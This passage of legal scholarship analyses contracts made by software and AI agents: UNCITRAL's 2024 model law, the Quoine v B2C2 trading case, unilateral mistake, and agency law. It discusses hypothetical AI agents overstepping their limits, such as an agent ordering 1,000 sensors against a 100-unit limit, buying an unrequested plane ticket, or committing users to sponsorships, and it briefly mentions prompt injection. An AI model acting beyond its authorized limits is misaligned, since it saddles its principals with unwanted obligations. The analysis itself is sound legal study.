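### Systems as tools, and claims against their providers

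UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Its 2024 law therefore refers to a system's "actions" and never to its decisions, and the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply an independent will. UETA's drafters also saw automated systems as tools, but the 2024 law's position is a rule about who is responsible for an output, and it doesn't depend on an assumption about how programs work. The rule would work the same way if philosophers concluded that some AI agents do have a will.

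Kern reads a 2023 United Arab Emirates statute as giving legal capacity to "modern technological means" while holding the business owner liable for what the technology does. For a seller, the practical result may be much the same as under a law that gives software no legal capacity, since a person pays in either case.

The earlier UNCITRAL texts were written on the assumption that each party programmed or operated its own system, or had someone do so on its behalf. The 2024 law was drafted for parties who use systems that other companies design and run, and over which they have little control. Even so, it has no rules on the relationship between a user and the provider. If a defect causes a manufacturer's agent to order too much, the manufacturer may have a claim against the provider, but only under their contract or some other law. The seller can deal with the manufacturer and ignore the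 companies behind the agent, while the manufacturer may have to bear the loss if the provider's terms of service disclaim responsibility.

### Unexpected actions under article 8

On its own, article 7 might leave users with the cost of every surprise, unless the general law of contract helped them. Article 8 adds a specific exception. UNCITRAL's official text prints the whole article in square brackets to show that it is optional. Where a state has enacted it and the parties have not agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action of the user's system if, in light of all the circumstances:

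- the user could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Both conditions must hold. The requirement about the other party's knowledge makes article 8 much narrower than the defence of "unpredictable operation" once proposed to UETA's drafters. A seller who had no reason to suspect a problem can hold the buyer to the deal, however strange the output was. In the case of the oversized order, article 8 would help the manufacturer only if something, such as a long history of small orders, should have made the seller suspicious.

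The article applies regardless of what caused the unexpected result. UNCITRAL explains that it covers programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties, as well as systems that work as designed but produce an odd result. Prompt injection would therefore be covered. If the seller planted the hidden text, the knowledge condition would be easy to meet.

Where article 8 applies, the user can deny that a contract exists, or only that a particular term is part of it. The article removes the other party's right to rely on the action but does not declare the contract void, so a user who likes the unexpected deal can presumably keep it.

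The requirement that the user could not reasonably have expected the action is hard to apply. Everyone who uses a language model knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. If that were enough to make a mistake expectable, article 8 would give no relief for the very systems that prompted it. The Guide contains a better reading, raised during the drafting, under which an action is unexpected if the user, knowing of it from the start, would not have made the contract or would have done so only on fundamentally different terms. This test depends on the deal the software made rather than on the software's reliability. It would also prevent users from escaping a contract over a trivial surprise, such as delivery on Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The test is not in the article itself, so a legislature that wants judges to apply it would be wise to put it there.

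### Why some delegates opposed it

The idea for article 8 came from a dissenting opinion in *B2C2 v Quoine*, a 2020 decision by Singapore's Court of Appeal about trading programs. According to UNCITRAL's record, some delegates called the provision "unworkable in practice", thought it might upset basic principles of contract law and wanted to delete it. They argued that the article would add little because businesses usually deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements. Delegates also doubted that a court could establish what a party had expected of each individual action, especially in dealings between two machines.

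Article 8 also departs from UNCITRAL's usual aim of having the same contract law apply whatever medium the parties use, because it applies only when a party has used an automated system. The Guide admits this. Suppose a country lets a seller undo a mistaken sale only if the buyer actually knew of the mistake. A seller whose clerk misquoted a price would be bound to a buyer who should have known but didn't. If the seller's software agent made the same error, the seller could get out of the sale under article 8. It is hard to see why using software should improve the seller's position.

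Supporters thought Article 8 would make the law more certain and businesses more confident in using automated systems. Their case is strongest where existing law has no good solution. The article doesn't replace the ordinary law of mistake, so it adds little and does little harm in a country that already grants relief when the other side should have known of an error. The objection about agreements between businesses is weaker for AI agents than for EDI, because two agents that have just found each other have no framework contract. The Commission kept the article as an option because various jurisdictions still did not accept its principle.

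### No rule on state of mind

Article 8 depends on what the other party knew, which is hard to establish if only its agent saw the message. Other rules of contract law that depend on intention, knowledge or good faith raise the same difficulty.

The drafters considered a separate article on this. It would have listed factors for a court to consider, and one suggestion was that a court could infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used. The Commission deleted the article in 2024. According to UNCITRAL, objectors said that the article offered only guidance, that the guidance would be relevant in only some cases, and that the parties were unlikely to have information about the design of a system that someone else operated. They thought courts were better placed to identify the relevant factors in each case.

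These criticisms of the draft are fair. A manufacturer that rents an agent makes no design choices that would show what it knew. But the deletion means the 2024 law doesn't answer the question that article 8 is most likely to raise between two AI agents. The alternative wording in the knowledge condition, "could reasonably be expected to have known", helps somewhat, because a judge can ask what a reasonable business in the seller's position would have noticed, without deciding whether the seller's software knew anything.

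### Disclosure and compliance

Article 9 preserves other laws that require disclosure, such as consumer, data protection and AI laws, together with their penalties for false or missing information, but it adds no disclosure duty of its own. The drafters considered adding one but dropped it because it would have created special requirements for contracts made without people. They discussed what information might be useful to the parties, including who had deployed a system, whether a customer was dealing with a machine, and what the operation logs contained. They also recognized that a party may be unable to disclose facts about a system if its provider keeps them secret.

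Under article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. An early idea was to require the operator to ensure that the system complied with the law, but the operator may be a third party, so the drafters applied the rule to the contracting parties instead. According to UNCITRAL, the article also covers breach of contract. If a seller's agent fails to book a delivery, the seller is responsible for the delay just as it would be if a clerk had made the mistake.

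### Which states have adopted it

No state is yet known to have enacted the core of the 2024 law. Kern, writing in 2026, found no national adoption to study.

In *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), the Parliament of Mauritius replaced the term "electronic agent" with "automated message system" and recognized contracts between such systems. These provisions, and the one on input errors, follow articles 12 and 14 of the 2005 Convention. The amendments contain no rule on attributing a system's actions or on unexpected actions. They take effect only when the government proclaims a date.

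Thailand's plans are closer to the 2024 law. From May 12 to June 15, 2026, the country's Electronic Transactions Development Agency held a public hearing on a complete redraft of its electronic transactions act. *Thailand Set to Overhaul Its E-Transactions Framework* (2026), by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes a provision that closely resembles article 8. Under it, an action that the system's user could not reasonably have anticipated may not bind the user if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unintended or unforeseeable. The draft still had to go to parliament, and the firm thought the process could take up to a year.

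In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted its own model law on digital trade, which may lead more countries to enact UNCITRAL's rules. It combines UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the 2024 law, in a form that member states can enact as a single statute. Member states may still choose not to enact it. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws in this field since the 1996 one.

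Businesses can use the 2024 law by contract before their legislatures enact it. Kern suggests that firms with a framework agreement refer to the law in it, or copy in the articles on recognition, attribution and unexpected actions. This works for a manufacturer and its regular supplier, but not for firms with no prior agreement.

### The proposal for a single text

UNCITRAL now has six texts on electronic commerce, written over almost 30 years, and they overlap. In 2024 the Commission asked its secretariat to review them and survey which states had adopted each one. The survey found uneven adoption, and in 2025 the Commission told the secretariat to combine the texts into one.

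In May 2026, UNCITRAL published an outline of a single text that would keep the 2005 rule on input errors and the 2024 rules on recognition, attribution and unexpected actions. The secretariat also raised the possibility that the 2024 attribution rule could replace article 13(2)(b) of the 1996 law and apply outside contracts. A customs declaration that an agent files would then be the act of whoever used the agent to file it. Article 8 appears in the outline without its square brackets, although the secretariat still describes it as optional. If the brackets do not return, states that enact the whole text will get article 8 by default, even though some delegates wanted to delete it.

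UNCITRAL discussed the outline in New York in July 2026. States supported continuing the work, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by a Russian research centre that attended as an observer. The centre thought it too early to settle the form or final scope of the new text. UNCITRAL also told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other expert bodies on model contract terms for automated contracting. The 2024 law provides a legislative framework but does not extend to supplying clauses for actual contracts, according to the institute's project description, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. In April, the European Commission also called for experts to help develop model terms and guidance for AI-driven contracts, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought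 by EU Commission*. If marketplaces and payment networks put such terms in the rules that every user accepts, two strangers' agents could have an agreed attribution procedure before they exchange their first message.

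## What happens when the software gets the deal wrong

Under both UETA and UNCITRAL's 2024 law, a price that a firm's agent quotes by mistake is still the firm's quote. Without exceptions to this rule, users would pay for every malfunction. Ooi (2019), in *Contracts Formed by Software*, considers that too harsh and turns to the law of mistake, which already lets people out of some deals they made in error. But that law depends on what each side believed and knew, and when two programs make a deal, there may be no person on either side who knew about it.

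The Singapore Court of Appeal gave this problem its fullest judicial treatment in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). *Rethinking mistake in the age of algorithms* (Ooi and Soh, 2020) describes the case as the first in which the highest court of a Commonwealth country ruled on how contract principles apply to automated trading software.

### The trades of April 19, 2017

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin (BTC) and Ethereum (ETH). It also traded on the exchange as a market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that others had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program fetched prices from other exchanges and placed orders based on them. Quoine's chief technology officer estimated that the company did about 98% of the market-making on the platform.

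On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update them in the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ETH for BTC. Nobody noticed, because the error notification was off. Over the next six days, other traders used up most of the remaining orders.

Two customers, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, were trading with ETH they had borrowed from Quoine. On the night of April 19, the platform's software calculated from the few remaining orders that the two customers might be unable to repay. It automatically closed their positions by buying ETH for them at the best price available.

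That price soon came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the platform. Without enough orders, it would have had nothing to base a price on and would have stopped working, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had given it a fallback, or "deep price", of 10 BTC for 1 ETH. The market rate was about 0.04 BTC. Boonen had first chosen a very high number for the deep price, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10.

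The customers therefore bought 309.2518 ETH from B2C2 for 3,092.517116 BTC, about 250 times the market price of roughly 12.4 BTC. Pulsar had only about 13.5 BTC, but the platform spent about 3,000 on its behalf because Quoine had not built in a check on whether customers had the money. The Court of Appeal counted 13 trades. The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), counted seven but gave the same totals.

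At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the BTC back out of B2C2's account.

### Why Quoine could not simply cancel

B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under the platform's terms, an order was "irreversible" once it was filled and the user notified. Quoine argued that the clause bound only its users, but the court found nothing in the wording to exempt Quoine.

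Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. One sentence in it allowed Quoine to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that a company cannot add a term to its contracts by uploading a page of risk warnings without telling anyone. In any case, the sentence covered prices that a user had not intended, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price that Boonen had set. The court also refused to read an unwritten right to reverse abnormal trades into the terms, because that right would have contradicted the irreversibility clause.

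Quoine's remaining argument rested on the law of mistake. The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two customers, so Quoine was relying on other people's mistake in contracts it was not a party to. The court assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could do this.

### Two kinds of unilateral mistake

Singapore has two rules on unilateral mistake. Under the common law rule, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A party that deliberately ignores an obvious mistake is treated as knowing about it, and a court may infer knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realised.

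The other rule comes from equity, a more flexible body of law that courts developed to soften the common law. Constructive knowledge is enough, meaning that a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known of the mistake. But that party must also have acted unconscionably, for instance by deliberately keeping quiet about its suspicions. The contract is then voidable rather than void. English courts seem to doubt that this rule exists.

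The leading Singapore case on both rules is *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005). An online shop advertised printers at far too low a price because of someone's error. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, according to LegalMatch's *When a Party to a Contract Makes a Unilateral Mistake*. The first buyer saw that the offer was too good to be true and alerted his friends, who also ordered. The court found that all six actually knew of the mistake, so the contracts were void.

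The buyers in *Digilandmall* read the price before using computers to place their orders. The trial judge in *Quoine* thought that, apart from the use of computers, *Digilandmall* was no different from a classic 1939 case about an obvious misquotation. In *Quoine*, by contrast, nobody on either side saw the price until the trades were over.

### The majority's reasoning

Four of the five appeal judges found for B2C2. They started with how the contracts had come about. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, the owner of a parking machine had made an offer to every driver in advance. The English High Court went further in *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), where it held that an insurer was bound by a policy it did not yet know about. Insurers had agreed criteria with a software company, and when a broker typed in a customer's details, the software calculated quotes, checked whether the insurer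 would take the risk and issued the policy. The majority held that B2C2 and the customers likewise had a contract as soon as one program accepted the other's offer.

This reasoning also affected how the majority dealt with mistake. Quoine wanted the court to imagine that the parties had met on a trading floor that night and to ask what they would have known and agreed. The majority called this wholly artificial because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had accepted that they would not know the terms beforehand.

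The judges then had to identify the mistake. The customers had believed that they were buying ETH at roughly the market price. The trial judge treated this as a mistake about the price, and so about a term of the contract. The majority disagreed, because both programs had worked as designed. B2C2's program offered ETH at the deep price, and the platform's bought at the best price available. In the majority's view, the customers' mistake was to assume that the platform would not fail.

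A false assumption of this kind does not make a contract void at common law, even when the other side knows about it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), a company settled a claim over delays to a ship after its employee miscalculated the amount due, thinking the ship had finished unloading on October 13 rather than October 24. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement stood because the unloading date was not one of its terms.

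This defeated Quoine's defence at common law. But the law was unsettled on whether relief was available in equity for a mistaken assumption, so the majority also considered what B2C2 had known.

The majority reasoned that because B2C2's software was deterministic, a court could trace its output back to the person who programmed it. The relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract was formed. The later part of that period matters because whoever runs a program may discover the other side's mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

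Under the resulting test, in paragraph 103 of the judgment, a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that nobody would accept the offer except by mistake, and whether the programmer meant to profit from the other side's error. The programmer doesn't need to have foreseen the particular mistake, only the type.

Boonen did not meet this test. He knew that the platform might run out of orders and that the deep price would then apply, but he thought a trade at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. His main aims were to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The trial judge had called the choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority accepted this. Boonen's e-mail came after the trades, so it could not show what he had known before them, and it read as if they had surprised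 him.

B2C2 therefore won on breach of contract, although it lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the BTC on trust. It did not get the coins themselves, because the trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand them over. The price of Bitcoin had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. A later hearing was to set the damages.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed with most of this, including that the customers had not been mistaken about a term. But he thought their error was as fundamental as the one in *Digilandmall* and would have used equity to undo the trades.

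His main objection was that the majority's test leaves out the state of the market when the contract is made. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the going rate will spot the mistake, but a programmer who wrote the code months earlier cannot know what the market will be like on the night of a trade. Under the test, the mistaken party would have to prove that the programmer thought nobody could ever trade at that price except by mistake. Boonen could always answer that he had been providing for an extraordinary market event, even though none had ever happened.

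Lord Mance, who called computers "outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what any reasonable trader on the exchange would have thought if told what was happening. He thought the only possible answer was that something had gone wrong. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see almost immediately that nothing remarkable had happened in the wider market, and he wrote to Quoine about a breakdown. Lord Mance considered it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the money after that.

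Quoine had been careless, but Lord Mance did not think this decisive, because most mistakes involve some carelessness and the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He was more concerned about third parties. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the BTC on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. This concern was one reason he preferred equity, which lets a court refuse to undo a voidable contract when innocent buyers would suffer. Nobody had argued that these sales should prevent relief.

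The majority answered that the parties had not bargained for a right to review the trades, and that the court should not give them one. Lord Mance replied that the law gives relief for misrepresentation or duress even to people who could have protected themselves by contract but did not.

The majority's view is somewhat persuasive for an exchange, where every user has accepted the same rules, including one that makes trades final. It is less persuasive for the sensor deal. Two firms whose agents have just found each other have not agreed to any rules about finality, and their use of software is weak evidence that they accepted the risk of every absurd price.

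### Criticism of the programmer test

Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whom the majority quoted, complained that the trial judge's approach required programmers to predict the future. The majority answered that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. That answer helps the mistaken party if the code was written to exploit errors, but not if the mistake had occurred to nobody when the code was written, even if it was obvious when the deal was made.

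Fu reports in *Algorithmic Contracts* that Low and Mik had further objections to the appeal judgment. They argued that the majority had focused on the wrong thing, because although B2C2's program was predictable, the market was not, and a price is only absurd in relation to a market. They also noted that Boonen was an unusually convenient witness, because he both wrote the software and made the business decisions. Complex programs usually have many programmers, who follow instructions from a boss or client, and many firms buy their software ready-made. Asking what the programmers of a commercial package knew about one customer's trade would make little sense.

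Dhanoa (2021), in *Making Mistakes with Machines*, thinks that B2C2 deserved to win but makes a similar criticism. When a lawyer drafts a contract, a court looks beyond the lawyer's intentions. When the contract is made by software, the court should likewise consider what the client told the programmer to do, or why the client chose one program over another. Otherwise a firm could buy software to exploit other people's errors and rely on the programmer's innocence.

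Dhanoa's criticism fits the trial judgment better than the appeal judgment. On appeal, the majority also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm", which would include a firm that bought its software. But the test in paragraph 103 refers only to the programmer, so a later court would have to decide how broadly to apply the wider phrase.

Fu's own concern is for ordinary users. The majority expected parties to protect themselves by contract, but the exchange writes the terms and its customers can only accept them. Quoine could have given itself a right to reverse trades, while a customer whose own software failed would have had no chance to do the same. The majority also distinguished between knowing that something is possible and seriously contemplating it. Fu thinks this distinction leaves users exposed to rare disasters, since few programmers seriously contemplate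 those.

The dissent has weaknesses too. Fu notes that when a court in Singapore or England undoes a contract, each side gets back what it handed over but isn't compensated for other losses from relying on the deal. A market maker that sells ETH and then buys replacement ETH elsewhere could lose money if a court later cancels the sale. German law compensates a party that justifiably relied on the contract, unless it knew or should have known of the mistake. Adding such a rule would make Lord Mance's approach fairer to a party that couldn't have noticed the mistake.

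Cheong and Zou would rely less on mistake. They argue that legislation against unconscionable deals could fill gaps in contract law's response to algorithmic contracting. They draw partly on section 2-302 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which they would apply on a sliding scale that balances unfairness in how the deal was made against unfairness in its terms. This could help a consumer whose agent accepts oppressive terms, but it is less likely to help a business that sold some sensors too cheaply.

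### Whose knowledge counts when an AI agent makes the deal

The majority could trace B2C2's offer back to Boonen because he had typed in the number 10. If an AI agent accepts an offer of sensors at $1.20, there may be no line of code or instruction that led to that particular acceptance. The trial judge, who compared the trading programs to a kitchen blender, saw that this might cause difficulty and left open what the law should be for a computer with "a mind of its own". He also declined to rule on Quoine's argument that courts should treat algorithms as the legal agents of the people who use them. Fu likewise considers it unsettled how Singapore courts would assess knowledge when the software is not deterministic.

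The knowledge of the company that trained the model is a poor test of mistake, even though that company is the nearest equivalent to a programmer. Its engineers knew nothing about the sensors, the seller or the market, and had no stake in the deal. If only their knowledge counted, almost no AI agent's deal could be undone for unilateral mistake.

The principal is a better choice. The manufacturer's owner decided to use the agent, wrote its instructions and would keep the profit from a mistake. The majority's phrase about the person running the algorithm also fits the principal. Suppose the owner tells the agent to look for sellers who have misplaced a decimal point and to order before they notice. A court should easily find the necessary knowledge and intention, even though the owner did not program anything and could not have predicted which seller would make the mistake.

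Most principals will give more ordinary instructions, such as to buy 100 sensors as cheaply as possible. They won't know about a mistake when the agent orders, because they aren't watching. A test based only on what the principal actually knew would therefore protect nearly every buyer that uses an agent, and would give the most protection to those that monitor it least. Relatedly, Ooi and Soh argue that for some kinds of automated software it may be impossible to find the knowledge that the doctrine requires, and that Lord Mance's approach may be a workable solution.

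Lord Mance's test avoids the problem, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have thought and not on how the software works. But it is harder to apply outside an exchange. ETH had a market price that anyone could look up, and the trades were at 250 times that price. A low price for a sensor may not be a mistake, because sensors vary in quality, sellers clear old stock and some new firms sell below cost to win customers. A court would need evidence of what similar sensors cost that day before it could call a price obviously wrong.

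An AI agent can also make a bad deal without malfunctioning. *I, Contract* (Giancaspro, 2023) examines this problem. If an agent misquotes a seller's price list, the quote can be compared with the correct price. But if the seller told the agent to negotiate whatever price it could get, and the agent gave in too easily at $9, there is no correct price to compare with, and contract law does not normally release people from a contract just because it was a poor bargain.

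### A remark in the log

An AI agent may leave evidence that Boonen's program could not. Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and the software around them may save it. Suppose the buyer's agent wrote that $1.20 was probably a typing error, since other suppliers charge about $12, and that it would be best to order quickly. Nobody at the manufacturer reads this until the seller sues. Did the manufacturer know of the mistake?

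If a purchasing clerk had thought the same and placed the order, the company could hardly have claimed ignorance. Under agency law, what an agent knows about a matter within its job generally counts as known to the principal. The rule is partly meant to stop firms from benefiting from what their staff know while denying knowledge of it. That reason applies to AI agents too. The manufacturer uses the agent because it can compare prices, and should not be able to disown the comparison when it is inconvenient.

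On the other hand, an AI agent is not a legal person, so the agency rule does not apply to it directly. The remark is also less reliable than a clerk's admission. The same model might not have generated it on another run, and the agent might have placed the order anyway. A cautious agent might flag half of all bargains as possible errors. If every such remark counted as actual knowledge, manufacturers would have reason to stop keeping logs or to choose agents that never comment on prices.

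A better approach would be to treat the remark as evidence of constructive knowledge. If software could tell from the available information that the price was probably a mistake, that is good evidence that a reasonable buyer could have too. The absence of a remark should count for much less, because otherwise a buyer could improve its position by keeping worse records. A court could still find actual knowledge if the principal had read the log before the order went out, or if the principal had deliberately set up the agent to buy despite such warnings, since that would come close to wilful blindness.

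In Singapore, the seller would have to show unconscionable conduct by the buyer as well as constructive knowledge of the mistake. Earlier case law ties such conduct to what the other party actually knew. Lord Mance would have allowed a court to find it in the buyer's insistence on keeping the bargain after a person had seen the mistake. On that view, the log would matter mainly as evidence of how obvious the mistake was.

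### Sensors at $1.20 under three rules

Suppose the seller lists the sensors at $12 each, but its agent quotes $1.20. The buyer's agent, which has permission to pay up to $12 each, orders 100 for $120 instead of $1,200. Nobody at either firm sees the price until the next day. The firms have no earlier agreement, and the seller wants to cancel.

Section 10 of UETA does not help the seller, because no individual made the error. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says the section lets the user of an agent reverse some of the agent's mistaken transactions, but the drafters' comments do not support that reading. The seller therefore has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

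American courts often consult the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law. Under section 153, which Dhanoa quotes, the mistake must concern a basic assumption on which the mistaken party made the contract and must have a material effect on the exchange. The contract is then voidable if the other party had reason to know of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A loss of $1,080 is unlikely to make enforcement against a business unconscionable, so the case would probably depend on whether the buyer had reason to know. The buyer's agent had seen the quote, and perhaps other suppliers' prices, but a court would have to attribute that information to the buyer.

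The seller could still lose if it bore the risk of the mistake under section 154. A party can bear that risk because it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. The buyer would argue that anyone who lets a language model quote prices without checking them has done that. Dhanoa suggests that courts make this the first question in disputes about automated contracts. The question is sensible, but a court that answered it too strictly would leave users of AI agents with no protection against mistakes.

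Article 8 of UNCITRAL's 2024 law suits these facts better, if the country has enacted it. The seller could not reasonably have expected its agent to charge a tenth of the list price, and would not have agreed to that price. If the buyer could reasonably be expected to have known this, it may not rely on the quote. The seller should therefore win if comparable sensors cost $11 to $13 everywhere else, but probably not if other firms were selling off similar stock at $2.

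Under the *Quoine* test, the seller could show a relevant mistake more easily than Quoine's customers could. The platform had bought ETH just as Quoine had programmed it to, whereas the seller's agent departed from the price list, so the mistake concerns the price itself, as in *Digilandmall*. But the seller would probably fail to prove the required knowledge, because the person who set up the buyer's agent only wanted sensors for $12 or less and had no plan to profit from anyone's error.

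| | Nobody saw the price | The buyer's owner noticed the mistake and let the agent order | The agent's log called the price a likely error, but nobody read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10 and US mistake law | Section 10 gives no relief; voidable if the buyer had reason to know and the seller did not bear the risk | Voidable, unless the seller bore the risk | Seller's case is stronger if the log counts as the buyer's information |
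| UNCITRAL article 8 | Buyer cannot rely on the quote if it should have known that the seller did not expect it | Buyer cannot rely on the quote | Log helps to show what the buyer should have known |
| *Quoine* majority | Contract probably stands | Void at common law | Contract probably stands, unless a court imputes the remark to the buyer |

The *Quoine* test would also give an uncertain result if the buyer had told its agent to look for pricing errors. Under paragraph 103, the buyer could argue that $1.20 might have been a genuine clearance price, so it did not know that only a mistaken seller would agree to it. But in the next paragraph, the majority described a programmer who realised that a mistake might arise and designed the program to exploit it. That description fits the buyer, and it is the better guide because the stricter wording of paragraph 103 would protect nearly anyone who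 could think of an innocent explanation.

The three rules also differ in their effect on later buyers. Suppose the seller shipped the sensors at once and the buyer's agent resold 60 of them to another firm, which bought in good faith, before anyone noticed the mistake. That firm can normally keep its sensors if the first sale is only voidable, as under the *Restatement*, but not if it is void, as in *Digilandmall*. Article 8 has no rule about resale, so the outcome would depend on the rest of the country's law. Singapore's common-law rule is the hardest of the three for the seller to satisfy, but it is also the worst for the second firm if the seller does satisfy it.

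## Who is bound when an agent exceeds its instructions

Both sides can see a wrong price, but a seller may not be able to tell that an agent has exceeded its instructions. If the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 sensors at $11 each, despite a limit of 100, the price looks ordinary and the quantity plausible to the seller, who has never read the agent's instructions. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 law attributes the order to the manufacturer, and UETA may do the same, but neither determines whether the manufacturer has to pay the $11,000.

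Somebody will lose money whether or not the manufacturer is bound. Suppose the manufacturer can resell the 900 sensors it doesn't need for $8 each, so that honouring the order costs it $2,700. If the law releases the manufacturer, the seller has to find another buyer for goods it made or bought for this order, and its loss may be about as large. Economists who study law would generally put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent such losses. The candidates are the manufacturer, the seller, the company that provides the agent and, on one theory, the agent itself.

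### Holding the user to whatever the software sends

Under the simplest rule, an AI agent is a tool and its user must honour every deal it makes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) comes close to this. It is a summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, and American courts often follow it. According to a comment on section 1.04, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It is an instrument of the person who uses it, and if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument.

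The rule makes economic sense for the sensor deal because the manufacturer can, at almost no cost, give its agent a payment card that declines anything over $1,200, while the seller can't enforce a limit it doesn't know about. The rule is also easy to apply, because once the seller has shown that the order came from the manufacturer's agent, nobody has to investigate the agent's instructions.

A federal appeals court reasoned along these lines in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972). An insurer's computer had reinstated a lapsed car policy and backdated it, so it covered an accident the customer had already had. The court held the insurer to the policy, reasoning that a computer acts only on the information and directions people give it, and that the insurer's own staff had made the errors. The case supports the seller of the sensors less than it seems to, because the manufacturer's staff gave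 a correct instruction and the agent departed from it, so a court may have no human error to trace the order to.

Allen and Widdison, whose 1996 article UETA's drafters cited, recognized that treating computers as mere means of communication puts the risk on the people best able to control the computers, but can also hold those people to deals they could not reasonably have foreseen. A card limit stops an $11,000 payment, but it doesn't stop an agent from accepting a no-returns clause or a five-year supply commitment that costs nothing that day.

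Even ordinary instruments do not always bind their users. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a lumber dealer telegraphed an offer to sell laths at "two ten" per thousand, and the telegraph company dropped the "ten". Maine's highest court held the dealer to $2.00 because it had chosen to use the telegraph, but let it recover the missing ten cents per thousand from the company. Courts that followed this approach generally made an exception if the recipient had reason to suspect an error. Otherwise, a seller could enforce an order it knew was wrong.

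### Applying agency law to software

Courts have long dealt with human agents who exceed their instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the main ways an agent can bind a principal. The principal grants actual authority expressly or by implication. Ostensible authority, which American lawyers usually call apparent authority, arises when the principal's own words or conduct represent to a third party that the agent has authority, and the third party reasonably relies on that representation.

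People tend to give AI agents short instructions, and implied authority fills the gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes it as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. That authority might not cover a case that *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes from Shavit and colleagues, in which a user tells an agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. No sensible assistant would think the ticket necessary, so the user has not authorised it. The oversized order is an easier case because the manufacturer set an express limit and the agent broke it.

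The seller would therefore have to rely on apparent authority. The seller's belief that the agent had authority must come from something the manufacturer did, so the agent's own assurance that it may buy 1,000 sensors is not enough. The manufacturer gave the agent an account and a means of payment, and let it deal with suppliers in the firm's name. That would normally be sufficient if the agent were a human purchasing manager, because suppliers know roughly what purchasing managers can order. Suppliers don't yet share a similar understanding of AI agents, but a court would probably still find apparent authority to buy 1,000 inexpensive components.

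The tool rule would bind a principal even to a kind of deal that the principal never appeared to authorize, but agency law might not. *Acting with AI* (2026) mentions personal agents that allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments. A user who lets an agent answer e-mail and arrange meetings has arguably done nothing to suggest that it can buy sponsorships, so under agency law that user might not have to pay.

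A principal can also lose this defence by ratifying the deal, which means accepting it after learning what happened. Ratification normally covers the whole transaction or none of it. If the manufacturer discovers the mistake and starts using the extra sensors anyway, it will probably owe the full $11,000.

All this assumes that agency law applies to software at all. Under the Restatement's definition, which Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes, the principal and the agent must both consent to the relationship, and a program has no legal capacity to consent. Chopra and White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that courts could use the rules on authority without treating software as a person. They distinguish three sources of error:

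- a specification error, in which the principal's instructions were careless;
- an induction error, in which an agent with some discretion generalises wrongly from deals that the principal accepted before;
- a malfunction of the software or hardware.

If the owner had mistyped the limit as 1,000, the agent would have had actual authority and the manufacturer would have to pay. A court could ask whether the agent appeared to the seller to have authority if the instruction was correct. Scholz makes a related proposal in a 2017 article also called *Algorithmic Contracts*, that courts treat some algorithms as "constructive agents" and apply agency law to the contracts they form, even though the algorithms are not agents in the ordinary legal sense.

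Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as how much discretion an AI agent has and whose interests it serves, and doubts that the usual solutions will work. Monitoring and enforcement may fail when systems make decisions that people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. An employer can discourage a clerk from exceeding a limit by checking some orders and threatening dismissal. Threatening dismissal has no obvious equivalent for software, and an agent might place a hundred orders before anyone checks the first.

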